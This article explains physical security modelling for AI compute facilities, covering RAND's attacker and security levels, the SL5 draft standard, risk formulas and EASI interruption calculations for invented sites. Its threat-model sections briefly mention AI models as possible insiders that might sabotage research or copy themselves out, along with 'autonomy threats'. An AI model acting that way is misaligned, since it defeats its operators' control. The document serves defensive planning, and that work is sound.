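# Physical security models for isolated and remote compute facilities

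## What a compute facility contains and how its protection is modelled

A compute facility, usually called a data centre, is a building or campus that houses servers or AI chips and the power, cooling and network links that keep them running. Its physical security covers whatever stops people, vehicles and objects from reaching that equipment, or limits the damage when they do. A physical security model is a simplified account of the facility, its possible attackers and its defences, which an assessor uses to judge whether the defences would hold against an attack.

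The methods used to model the protection of compute facilities are older than the facilities themselves. Much of the arithmetic comes from the nuclear industry, where engineers began asking in the 1970s whether the mathematics of reactor accidents could also describe theft and sabotage. A good part of the rest comes from government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. AI changed the contents that need protecting. A facility that trains large AI models holds model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, puts the investment behind a leading model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars.

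*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, February 2026) surveyed the widely used security standards and found that they were not designed for AI training. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary draft of a standard that is, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. SL5 is the highest level on a five-step scale from RAND, a US research organisation, and means protection against the most capable states.

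### From the fence to the chip

An intruder on foot meets the fence first and then the walls, and by then has gained little beyond a closer look. The openings deserve more attention than the walls. Data centres have extensive heating and cooling systems, and *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), advice from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, recommends grilles or cages on any vent, duct or wastewater pipe wide enough for a person. It also suggests mesh over narrow ducts, because someone inside could pass a storage drive out through one and avoid the search at the door.

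A compute facility depends on cables and power supplies outside its fence, so an attacker who only wants to stop the machines may not need to approach the site. Fibre-optic cables run through chambers under manhole covers, where an intruder can damage or tamper with them. Barnett and Wilson, two directors at the consultancy Toro Solutions, point out that electricity may come from a substation several miles away with far less protection, and that two supplies that look independent on a diagram may share a route.

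An attacker can also stop the servers by interfering with their cooling. Whoever controls the building management system, the computer that runs ventilation, humidity, power and fire alarms, can cause an outage without touching a server. *Data Center Security* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reports a similar case outside the industry, in which attackers got into refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026 and raised the temperatures until the shops had to discard stock.

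Equipment enters and leaves a facility through the loading dock. A component that someone altered earlier can easily get in this way, because the facility's own staff will carry it to the rack. Discarded drives that still hold data can leave the same way, so techUK's *Data Centre Security*, guidance for owners that draws on the UK's security authorities, includes the question of whether operators audit the destruction of old equipment.

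The fibre ends in a meet-me room, where telecoms companies connect their networks to each other and to the customers' racks. Traffic sometimes crosses that room unencrypted, so an intruder there could intercept it. NPSA counts the room as part of the site's boundary even though it sits deep inside the building. Meet-me rooms are found in buildings that several customers share, but the same reasoning applies to the point where outside cables enter a site with a single owner.

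The data hall contains rows of racks. In a conventional hall, anyone on the floor can reach the machines' front panels, and Google (2024) describes how easily such a person could push a USB stick carrying malicious software into an exposed port. Google treats the area from arm's length of a machine to the software running on it as a separate security zone. It removes or disables ports, encloses some racks, and watches for combinations of signals. For example, if a rack-door alarm goes off as a machine's case is opened, Google's systems can wipe sensitive data, cut the rack off from the network and move the work elsewhere. This is Google's account of its own practice, and it gives no figures on how often the controls fail.

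Administrators run the servers over a separate management network, which connects to a small control computer inside each one. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of this network can spread across a whole cluster, and recommends giving the network the strictest protection in the building. IAPS also lists this network among the routes a thief could use to send model weights out.

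The accelerator is the specialised chip that does the AI computation. Data can stay encrypted on disks and cables, but during computation it exists unencrypted in the chip and its memory. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want data to stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator, and the parts that handle it unencrypted to be protected against tampering. They note that chip vendors' own threat models (written statements of who might attack, what they want, and what means and access they have) exclude physical attack. A chip's electromagnetic emissions and power use can also reveal secrets such as encryption keys, and IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against anyone who can measure them.

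### Four harms

techUK's guidance sorts attackers' aims into acquiring information, tampering with it and disrupting services. For a compute facility it helps to add the theft of equipment, since missing hardware and copied data call for different defences.

**Theft of information** is hard to notice because the original stays in place. Nobody can memorise terabytes of model weights, so a thief has to take them out through a cable, over a covert channel or on a physical object. Thiergart and colleagues use this constraint to protect the weights by physically capping the rate at which data can leave the innermost part of the network, the "weight enclave". The cap must also cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers save during training so that a run can resume after a failure, because these are nearly as useful to a thief as the finished weights. Algorithms are harder to protect,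 because an employee can remember an idea and leave with it.

**Theft of equipment** leaves a visible gap in a rack. The chips are expensive, and WilmerHale notes that US export controls are meant to keep advanced ones away from adversaries, so a state has a motive to steal them that an ordinary burglar lacks.

**Covert alteration** means implanting a device, modifying firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) or sabotaging a training run. The attacker gains continuing access or leaves the model with hidden faults, but the advantage lasts only until someone notices.

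**Destruction or outage** requires the least of an attacker, who has to reach the equipment or its supplies but does not have to take anything away. The drone attack on Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 required no one on site. Losses can also be large without an attacker. techUK describes a March 2021 fire that destroyed one of four data centres on the Strasbourg campus of French company OVHcloud and damaged another.

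NPSA recommends two approaches, which match these harms fairly well. Against forcible attack, meaning theft or terrorism, the defender should deter, detect and delay, so that help arrives before the loss. Against covert attack, such as espionage, the defender should build barriers, control access and detect, starting as close to the asset as possible and working outwards. The second approach leaves out delay because a spy who is held up by a lock for an hour but goes unnoticed has still succeeded. The match is imperfect, since a burglar can snatch a drive full of data and an employee can quietly sabotage a cooling pump, but planning only for break-ins would still leave perhaps half the problem unaddressed.

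The harm an owner wants to prevent also affects how the facility is built. Thiergart and colleagues use ICD 705, the US rules for constructing rooms that hold intelligence material, to a degree that depends on whether the owner fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys or also sabotage and the theft of algorithms.

### What "remote" and "isolated" mean

A remote facility is one far from towns and outside help. Remoteness is better measured by the time outside responders take to arrive than by distance. In Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a writer with decades in policing writes that a dispatcher will send whoever is available, and that the officer at the gate may not know what the building is. Measured by response time, a site on the edge of a city with two patrol cars on duty could be more remote than a rural site beside a barracks.

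Remoteness slows repair as well as rescue. According to techUK, engineers could not remotely fix the misconfiguration that took Meta's services offline for more than six hours in October 2021, and had to travel to the data centres.

"Isolated" has two senses that need separate names. It can mean that a facility is closed to the public and admits only staff, contractors and escorted visitors, or that its computers have no connection to outside networks, which is called an air gap. Neither implies the other, and neither implies remoteness. An air-gapped room can be in a city centre, for example, and a remote desert campus can be openly connected to the internet. The term "air gap" also needs a defined boundary. The network that Thiergart and colleagues propose has no external connections, yet it may use encrypted links to join several distant facilities and offices, so its traffic can cross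 hundreds of miles of cable owned by others.

### The kinds of model in use

Whether a facility is secure depends on who might attack it. The security models in use differ in how they define these attackers.

Attacker tiers rank adversaries by capability, from amateurs to states, so that an owner can choose which level to protect against. AI companies and their critics usually cite RAND's scale. A design basis threat, a term from nuclear security, describes the particular attacker a facility must be built to defeat, including the number of people, their tools and any inside help. Timeline models start from such an attacker and compare the time the intruder needs with the time responders need. *EASI Model*, an appendix to a standard textbook on physical protection, sets out the best-known of these models, which calculates the chance that an alarm reaches the response force while it still has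 time to act.

Control checklists, by contrast, list protective measures without modelling an attacker. The usual base is NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue, alongside the international standard ISO 27001 and the audit scheme SOC 2. Many NIST entries leave details for the organisation to specify. One calls for access control vestibules, pairs of interlocking doors that admit one person at a time, at locations the organisation chooses. Thiergart and colleagues specify every entry and exit point of the zones where protected information may be present, but an organisation could list only its main entrance and still satisfy the entry.

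This is the best argument for Barnett and Wilson's advice to consider who might target the site before turning to fences and cameras. They warn that a site can do well against a recognised framework and still look very different to an attacker. Checklists help stop people forgetting things and give customers and auditors something to verify, but an owner cannot use them to determine how much protection is enough.

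### The risk expression

The question of how much is enough has a standard formula. Biringer (2007), in *Security Risk Assessment*, training slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, writes it as:

R = PA × (1 − PE) × C

R is the risk, PA is the likelihood of an attack, and PE is the effectiveness of the security system, meaning the chance that it defeats the attack. One minus PE is therefore the attacker's chance of success. C is the consequence, in money, lives or lost service.

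For example, suppose a successful theft would cost $500 million and the protection works 80% of the time. If PA is one attack in a hundred years, the risk is $1 million a year. An upgrade that raises PE to 90% halves the risk, saving $500,000 a year, so it is well worth a price of $200,000 a year. If PA is instead one attack in ten thousand years, the same upgrade to the same building saves only $5,000 a year and is not worth the price.

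Nobody has a value for PA. *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security* (Wyss, 2022) lists what an analyst would have to estimate to obtain one. Some person or group, perhaps unknown today, must exist in the period in question and want the outcome. They must find a weakness, obtain the tools and skills, accept the odds of failure and the cost, and prefer this target to every other opportunity they know of. *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security* (Durán, Wyss and colleagues) concludes that for extreme and very rare attacks the uncertainty can span several orders of magnitude, which is wider than the hundredfold gap in the example above.

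More data would not fully solve this problem. In *Engineered Surety Using the Risk Equation (EnSURE)*, Jaeger meant the same formula to cover natural events too, and it works better there because the chance of a flood does not depend on the strength of the levee. Durán and colleagues stress that attackers choose targets they believe they can beat, or assemble enough force to beat the one they want. PA therefore depends on PE and C, so the three factors cannot be estimated separately and then multiplied as if independent. Strengthening one site may lower its PA and raise a neighbour's. Norman Rasmussen, who led the 1970s study that founded modern reactor risk analysis, rejected the method for security on similar grounds.

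Analysts work around the missing attack probability in several ways. In her slides, Biringer replaces it with a relative score of high, medium or low for each type of attacker and each unwanted event, and states that the score is not a probability. Others assume that the attack happens and calculate only (1 − PE) × C, known as conditional risk. Durán and colleagues object that this narrows attention to the attack itself and can lead analysts to overlook cheaper remedies, such as denying attackers the information they need to plan or keeping spare capacity elsewhere. They propose estimating how difficult each attack would be and making the easiest damaging one harder. That seems the better approach for a compute facility, because a second fence adds little protection while a maintenance firm's staff can still log in to the cooling controls from home.

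Wyss accepts PA only for short-term decisions. When intelligence points to a particular target, even a rough estimate helps decide where to send guards over days or weeks, but it cannot support long-term decisions such as where to build and how thick to make the walls.

### Three invented sites

Three hypothetical sites have the same building, chips and weights, and differ only in the response. Response times run from the call for help to the responders' arrival.

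| | Site A (invented) | Site B (invented) | Site C (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | City | Remote | Remote, identical to site B |
| First responders | Police | Police; no armed guards | On-site response force |
| Arrival | 12 minutes | 45 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Within a 15-minute limit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Within a 5-minute limit | No | No | No |

The two limits come from Thiergart and colleagues, who adopt the alarm-response times in the US rules for intelligence rooms. The limit is 15 minutes where staff lock the material in approved containers and 5 minutes where it is accessible outside them. A rack of running chips looks more like material left out than material in a safe, so the 5-minute limit seems the fairer test. Even the hypothetical site C, which has its own response force, exceeds that limit by three minutes.

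Sites with identical contents can still differ in the other factors in the risk expression. A visible force at site C may deter some attackers, which would lower PA by an amount nobody can measure. An outage may also cost more at sites B and C than at site A, because repair crews, like the police, have farther to travel.

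## Choosing the attackers to plan for

Sites A, B and C hold the same chips and weights, and whether each is secure depends on the attacker. A burglar who needs 40 minutes after setting off the alarm would fail at sites A and C but get away from site B, where the police take 45 minutes to arrive. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited a technician could succeed at all three, because no alarm would sound and nobody would call for help.

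The owner names the attackers in a threat model. To write one, the owner lists the assets and the attackers, identifies the means and access each attacker would need to achieve its aim, decides which of the resulting attacks the site must defeat, and records who will deal with the others.

### From assets to decisions

It is better to begin with the assets, because an owner who begins with attackers tends to plan for the most vivid one. For an AI company, Thiergart and colleagues list the models that the company judges dangerous or valuable enough to need the highest protection, along with the research and software that would help a rival build similar ones. They also list the data going into the models, which an attacker could poison, and the answers coming out, which a rival could use to train an imitation. A compute facility also has chips, power and cooling to protect. For each asset,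 the owner notes whether the worry is that someone will read it, alter it or make it unavailable.

The list of attackers should include the host country's government and the facility's own AI models, even if owners would rather leave them out. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, assumes for most of its analysis that a hostile state is foreign and working in secret, but warns that companies will find protection much harder where the local intelligence services have a record of using state power at home. Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models as possible insiders, since a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or copy itself out. Their draft does not yet include measures aimed specifically at that threat.

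Planners can shorten the list by matching attackers' aims to their means and access. A vandal has no use for model weights, and a spy who is quietly reading a company's data has little reason to burn the building down. The table shows what might remain for site B.

| Attacker (invented, site B) | Aim | Means and access | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | Sell the chips | Power tools and a van, no inside help | Site must defeat |
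| Arsonist | Stop the servers | No special skill, reaches the fence and the substation | Site must defeat at the fence; power company protects the substation |
| Criminal group with a recruited technician | Sell chips or data | Valid badge, months to prepare | Site must defeat |
| Foreign intelligence service | Copy weights unnoticed | Recruited staff, altered equipment, years to prepare | Site must detect and limit; government supplies warnings |
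| Foreign armed forces | Destroy the site | Military weapons | Left to the state; owner keeps copies elsewhere |

The decisions in the last column commit the owner to spending money. Site B has no armed guards, so its owner can promise to defeat the thieves only by installing barriers that delay them for 45 minutes after the alarm or by hiring a response force.

There is no neutral way to make these decisions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) considers what it would take for an organisation to protect a given asset against an attacker of a given capability. It deliberately leaves the choice of asset and attacker to the organisation, and allows that the organisation may want strong protection for its weights and much weaker protection for its research ideas. A threat model should therefore give the reason for each decision, so that later readers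 can tell whether the reason still holds.

### RAND's five attackers

Most discussions of AI security describe attackers using the operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, that RAND published in 2024. The categories measure an operation's resources, regardless of who is behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions in full.

| Category | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget | Starting position |
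|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; insiders have access but far fewer resources |
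| OC4, standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The OC5 budget is a hundred times the OC4 budget, so a facility that could withstand a capable intelligence agency's ordinary operations might still be far from withstanding its top-priority ones. The budgets also understate what states can do. RAND points out that a state reuses tools and networks it has already paid for, so its next operation costs much less than the same operation would cost a criminal starting from nothing.

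Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs to thwart the operations in the category with the same number. "Thwart" carries some hedging, since RAND defines an SL3 system as one that can *likely* stop crime syndicates or insiders. The levels are cumulative, and their physical requirements grow with them:

- At SL1 it is enough to use a cloud provider's data centre.
- SL2 calls for guards, entry only for authorised people, and a log of restricted visits. RAND leaves insiders out of its threat model at this level, although it considers them one of the biggest risks to a system that has reached it.
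- At SL3 the site is guarded or locked at all times, staff sweep it for intruders and unauthorised devices, and testers try to break in.
- SL4 adds more guards and electronic surveillance, meticulous records of all access, and a ban on devices near the place where the weights are stored.

The researchers based these lists on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from AI companies. They compiled 38 ways of stealing weights and used the experts' views to score how feasible each would be for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They generally assigned a protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it prevents, then made adjustments after discussion. The scores are rounded summaries of opinion, which RAND describes as a conceptual "center of mass".

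The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on the attacks that matter most to a physical assessor: unauthorised physical access, supply chain attacks, human spies and reading secrets from a machine's emanations. They also agreed less about states than about criminals. RAND suspects that its scores are too low, because many sophisticated attacks stay secret.

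A score describes a single operation, and a determined attacker can try again. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though these would not all be aimed at one company.

The scale also covers only theft and copying of model weights. RAND's 2024 study leaves out attacks on a model's integrity or availability, so an owner's claim of SL3 protection in RAND's sense doesn't cover whether a fire would stop the servers.

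Few companies seemed to have reached the higher security levels (SLs) when outsiders last estimated their progress. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3. Thiergart (2025) guessed in a talk, *Security*, that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. Companies' levels may have changed since then. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls for reaching SL3, designed to be feasible within six to twelve months.

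### The SL5 draft and its adversary

Thiergart and colleagues based the adversary in their draft standard of March 2026 almost word for word on RAND's top category: about 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion, backed by a state's infrastructure. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group within the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. The group wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to operate at that level now.

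The draft mainly considers a company close to automating AI research itself. It argues that, at that point, a model would be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for the access the company could sell, and that rival states would want either to acquire the model or to stop it. The draft therefore covers integrity and availability, which RAND's study of weight theft set aside.

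Thiergart's talk argues more fully for taking sabotage seriously. A rival state that has caught up gains little by stealing. But if automated research makes progress much faster, a state that loses weeks or months to sabotage at the wrong moment may never make up the lost time, so each side has more reason to attack the other. She concedes that nobody knows how long a recovery would take. The argument depends on a speed-up that may not be so sudden, but it is still a reason for an owner not to assume that its site becomes less of a target once a rival catches up.

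Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia apply the same reasoning more broadly. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) describes their model of two competing countries, each of which can build up its own chips, electricity, water, data and workforce or degrade the other's. Large AI data centres make good targets because their locations are known and they cannot be moved.

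The draft is still an early version, numbered 0.1 in a working copy that Thiergart and colleagues marked as updated on June 4, 2026. It lists 43 controls as additions to the NIST catalogue. These cover only measures that need years of preparation, and an SL5 facility would need many more. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief are among the contributors, but according to the acknowledgements, this does not necessarily mean they endorse the contents.

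The team also leaves some large questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to resist such an adversary. Neither this draft nor NIST's separate draft on AI data centres, released for comment until September 2026, has the force of a regulation. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes the NIST draft as voluntary, although earlier NIST publications have ended up in government contracts.

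### Theft and sabotage lead to different buildings

After choosing an adversary, the owner must also choose which of its aims to defeat, because the intelligence-room rules that apply under the SL5 draft depend on that choice. Thiergart and colleagues' concerns beyond the theft of weights and keys include sabotage, the theft of algorithms, and "autonomy threats", meaning AI systems that act against their operators.

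The reasons given for individual rules suggest how the choice of attackers would work out. In the protected areas, called Red Zones, the walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with no gaps and normally no windows, which is useful against nearly any intruder. Shielding keeps electromagnetic signals from escaping, and power conditioning stops anyone from analysing the electricity supply. Both matter for an encryption key, which could leak in a few bytes.

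The walls must also muffle sound enough to prevent eavesdropping. This probably does little to protect terabytes of weights, which are too large to convey in speech, but it would protect an algorithm that two engineers are discussing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that ideas in general can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An owner who cares about algorithms must therefore protect the rooms where people talk as well as the server rooms. The SL5 draft requires even a city office to be a Red Zone if staff use the protected network from it.

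Protection against theft sometimes conflicts with protection against sabotage. To make theft harder, the draft keeps each weight enclave within a single building, and RAND wants companies to hold their copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. Someone planning for sabotage would want spare copies and machines in several places, so that one fire or attack could not stop the work. But thieves could steal any of those copies or intercept them in transit between sites. Encrypted backups with separately stored keys reduce the conflict, but the backup site still needs enough chips to run or continue training the model, and those chips have to decrypt the weights to use them.

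A second copy of the weights helps a site recover from sabotage but gives thieves another target, which is a reason to rank the aims in the threat model. If the owner writes only that the site must prevent "theft and sabotage", the architect has to decide whether to keep the second copy.

### Attackers the scale fits badly

Writing on AI security focuses mostly on states, but a facility will probably face less capable attackers more often. RAND's lower categories describe some of them. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate attacks on research ideas, the experts rated several as feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks succeed mostly because of the defender's mistakes. Physical attack tools have also become cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote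 control of a device.

Known losses at large technology companies fit this pattern. RAND lists Microsoft among the organisations that suffered serious breaches despite heavy spending on security, and cites a 2022 report that the hacking group Lapsus$ had stolen some of Microsoft's source code. Thiergart describes a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Neither case required forced entry. RAND also reports that at least one leading AI model, and arguably two, leaked irreversibly.

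The scale is a poor guide to burglars and arsonists because it ranks attackers by how well they can steal weights. RAND measures the lower categories by expertise in information security, which nobody needs to set fire to a generator. An arsonist might count as OC1 by budget and skill and still cause more damage than an OC3 group that copies some files. Planning for a higher category may therefore give an owner no extra protection against someone who only wants to break things.

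RAND puts well-resourced terrorist groups in OC3, alongside criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, because defending against each of them takes a comparable investment. It acknowledges that the measures overlap only partly. A company could therefore spend heavily on defences against criminal hackers and remain exposed to an armed group.

The sensible remedy is to rate each attacker separately on what it could take and what it could damage. For site B, the arsonist would then rank near the bottom on theft and near the top on outage, which would show the owner that the substation needs attention even if no spy is interested in it. The ratings also need revisiting because, as WilmerHale notes, AI tools can expand the cyber capabilities of less sophisticated attackers, so a group that belongs in OC2 this year may not stay there.

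### A design basis threat, and where the state takes over

A category such as OC5 indicates how much effort an owner should expect from attackers, but an architect cannot work out how strong a wall must be from a budget of $1 billion. Most of the 1,000 people in an OC5 operation would never come near the site, because they would be writing software, recruiting staff or altering equipment in a factory. A design basis threat adds the missing detail by specifying which people to plan for and what equipment they would have.

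A hypothetical design basis threat for site B might include two attacks. In the forcible attack, four people arrive in a van with cutting tools and a floor plan, helped by an employee who will disable one sensor but will not fight. In the covert attack, a technician with a valid badge has ten minutes alone with a rack. Because the employee can disable a sensor, the alarm should not depend on any single one. Better locks on the outer doors will not stop the technician, whose badge is genuine. If the forcible attack involved eight people or explosives, the walls and the response force might have to change.

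The specification also sets a boundary between the attacks the operator must defeat and those it plans to receive help with. RAND's list of physical attacks on weights includes both an armed break-in and a military takeover, and for a company the boundary plausibly lies somewhere between them. No private owner can be expected to stop an army or strikes like those on Gulf data centres in March 2026. An armed break-in is harder to place. At site A the owner might reasonably rely on the police, but at site B the same police would arrive after the attackers had left, so the owner must either move the boundary or pay for guards.

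The threat model should cover attacks beyond the boundary as carefully as those within it. The worst outcome is an attack that the owner and the state each expect the other to handle. A useful record lists which agency is responsible, how to reach it, how soon it can arrive, and whether it has agreed to come. It should also include help that arrives long before any attack, such as intelligence warnings and background checks, because Belfield expects companies to need advice and support from their intelligence and security agencies at SL4 and SL5. If the owner's own government is a listed attacker, this part of the threat model fails, and the owner would have to rely more on keeping valuable assets in another country.

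A company that chooses which attacker to plan for has an incentive to choose one it can already beat. RAND researchers studied how other high-risk industries, including nuclear and chemical, enforce their security rules, and found that effective regimes need capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. An owner who writes its own design basis threat has supplied only the requirements. It can partly make up for this by having an outside body review the choice of attacker as well as the defences, which would catch the omissions that suit the owner most.

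### Whether to plan for the most capable states

Planning for OC5 may look pointless. RAND notes that US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme and Google have all suffered serious breaches, and it is hard to believe that an AI company would do better than all of them. Thiergart also considers SL5 extremely hard to reach. She expects the strict separation of information common in US government programmes to reduce AI companies' productivity more than they could bear. She also thinks it would be extremely hard to persuade leading engineers to move to the desert to work beside the data centre, which matters a good deal for remote sites. Training a model across several distant sites may not be feasible under the draft standard.

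Supporters reply that security is a matter of degree. Thiergart argues that even an incomplete effort can make an attack far more expensive. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme that would protect AI systems from the overwhelming majority of attackers and give the government the option of protecting them from the most capable states. They are right that partial security helps, but the benefit depends on the defences being balanced. RAND stresses that strong protection against one kind of attack does not protect against the others. For example, shielding a hall adds little if a contractor with a valid badge can walk in and attach a device to a rack.

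The better reply concerns time. Thiergart and colleagues confine their draft to measures that companies cannot add at short notice, such as the construction of the building and the security features of the chips. An owner can compare the cost of including such a measure now with the cost of adding it later. It is worth including if

E < p × R

where E is the extra cost during construction, R is the extra cost of adding it afterwards, including the time lost, and p is the chance that the site will ever need it. Suppose that shielding a hall costs $20 million during construction and $150 million once the hall is full of running machines. The shielding is then worth including if the owner sees more than a 13% chance of needing it. These figures are invented, and real ones could easily point the other way.

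The formula partly avoids the difficulty of estimating PA, the unknown likelihood of attack in the risk expression. It instead uses p, the chance that the owner, a customer or a regulator will one day demand this level of protection, which depends largely on what the site will be used for. A company can estimate p better than it can predict the plans of a foreign intelligence service. The formula does not justify buying everything early. Extra patrols can wait until they are needed, because adding them later costs little more than adding them now, but wall thickness and site choice are close to permanent.

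An owner can plan for the top category without hardening a whole campus. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that would only run trained models, using devices that let data pass in one direction. Their limited connectivity and fixed software would make them unsuitable for much research. An owner who expects to hold a few very valuable models might do better to build one small facility of this kind and protect the rest of the campus against criminals, insiders and arsonists.

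## Calculating whether an intruder is stopped in time

The forcible attack in site B's design basis threat involved four people with cutting tools. Whether they get away with the chips depends on how long they still need after somebody notices them and how long help takes to arrive. In the 1970s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories built a method for nuclear sites that compares these two times. *EASI* (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption; Bennett, 1977) presented a version that an analyst could run on a programmable pocket calculator. *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Garcia, 2001), a textbook that also covers sensors, entry control and delay, later gave the method a chapter.

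### Detection, delay and response

A protection system can deter attackers or defeat them. Training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory recommend designing for defeat, and note that deterrence is hard to measure and does not work on everyone. Defeating an attacker requires detection, delay and response. Detection means that a sensor or guard notices the intruder and a person judges the alarm to be real. Delay is the time that doors, walls, locks and distance add to the intrusion. Response is the time it takes people who can stop the attack to arrive.

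The assessor writes down an adversary path, the ordered list of steps the attacker must take to reach the target and finish the job. At each detection point on the path, the assessor estimates how much time the attacker would still need if the alarm sounded there. Time spent before the first alarm does not count as delay, so a long desert track that the attacker crosses undetected adds no protection.

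The same thieves follow the same path at all three invented sites. They cross the fence, then force the building door and the data hall door. Sensors have a 0.5 chance of detecting them at the fence, 0.7 at the building door and 0.9 at the hall door. The thieves need another 15 minutes to finish after crossing the fence, 13 after the building door and 9 after the hall door.

At site A the police take 12 minutes. They arrive in time if the alarm sounds at the fence or the building door, and three minutes late if it first sounds at the hall door. The building door is site A's critical detection point, the last place on the path where an alarm still leaves the responders enough time. The thieves have a 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 chance of passing the first two sensors unnoticed, so the probability of interruption is 0.85. Site C's guards need 8 minutes, so an alarm at the hall door is also early enough,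 and the probability of interruption is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.985. Site B's responders take 45 minutes, which is too long even after a fence alarm. Site B therefore has no critical detection point, and its probability of interruption would be zero even with perfect sensors.

The response time in this comparison has to start when the sensor triggers, but the times for the three sites start with the call for help. Before the call, an operator has to see the alarm, look at the video and decide whether there is a threat, according to slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2024). If that takes two minutes at site A, the response time rises to 14 minutes, an alarm at the building door comes too late for responders to stop the intruder, and the probability of interruption falls from 0.85 to 0.5.

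### The EASI formula

A drop that large from a two-minute change is a warning about fixed times. Police cars and thieves vary, so EASI gives each time an average and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the actual times scatter around the average. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, set out the mathematics, which for three detection points comes to:

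PI = a₁r₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂r₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)a₃r₃

rᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.7zᵢ)), where zᵢ = (Tᵢ − G) / √(sᵢ² + g²)

- PI is the probability of interruption.
- aᵢ is the chance that detection point i raises an alarm that reaches the responders. It equals the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the message gets through.
- rᵢ is the chance that the responders arrive in time after an alarm at point i.
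- Tᵢ is the average time the intruder still needs after point i, and sᵢ is its standard deviation.
- G is the average response time, and g is its standard deviation.
- e is the constant 2.718.

The first term covers thieves whom the fence detects, the second covers those the fence misses but the building door detects, and so on. Each zᵢ is the responders' average margin divided by its uncertainty. Bennett and Sasser assume that both times are independent and normally distributed. The 1.7 comes from a close approximation to the normal curve that a 1970s calculator could compute.

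The standard deviations below are 30% of each average, the ratio that *Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia National Laboratories training exercise, uses for almost every task. The calculations also assume that every alarm gets through immediately. The calculation for site A follows.

| Detection point | Chance of getting this far unnoticed | Alarm chance (a) | Average margin, minutes | Uncertainty in margin, minutes | Chance of arriving in time (r) | Contribution to PI |
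|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 1 | 0.5 | +3 | 5.8 | 0.71 | 0.354 |
| Building door | 0.5 | 0.7 | +1 | 5.3 | 0.58 | 0.203 |
| Hall door | 0.15 | 0.9 | −3 | 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.033 |

The contributions add up to 0.59, well below the 0.85 calculated with fixed times, because Site A's margins of one and three minutes are small compared with an uncertainty of five or six minutes.

| | Site A (invented) | Site B (invented) | Site C (invented) |
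|---|---|---|---|
| Average response | 12 minutes | 45 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Critical detection point | Building door | None | Hall door |
| PI with fixed times | 0.85 | 0 | 0.985 |
| PI from EASI | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.84 |

The exact normal curve gives 0.58, 0.01 and 0.84, so the shortcut makes little difference. Whether task times vary independently matters slightly more. Bennett and Sasser assume they do, so a slow fence crossing and a quick door breach partly cancel out. The table instead takes 30% of the whole remaining time, which assumes that a well-equipped crew is quick at every task. That seems the safer assumption, and dropping it would raise site A only to about 0.61.

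EASI is most useful for showing which improvement is worth buying. In Bennett and Sasser's example, a saboteur crosses an open yard under a camera with a 0.3 chance of detecting him, then passes two doors whose sensors each have a 0.97 chance. The guards need four minutes to respond, and the probability of interruption is only 0.35. The door sensors add little to this probability because the first triggers with 3.6 minutes left and the second with six seconds left. Raising the camera's chance of detection to 0.8 increases the probability of interruption to 0.75, while halving the response time instead increases it to 0.91.

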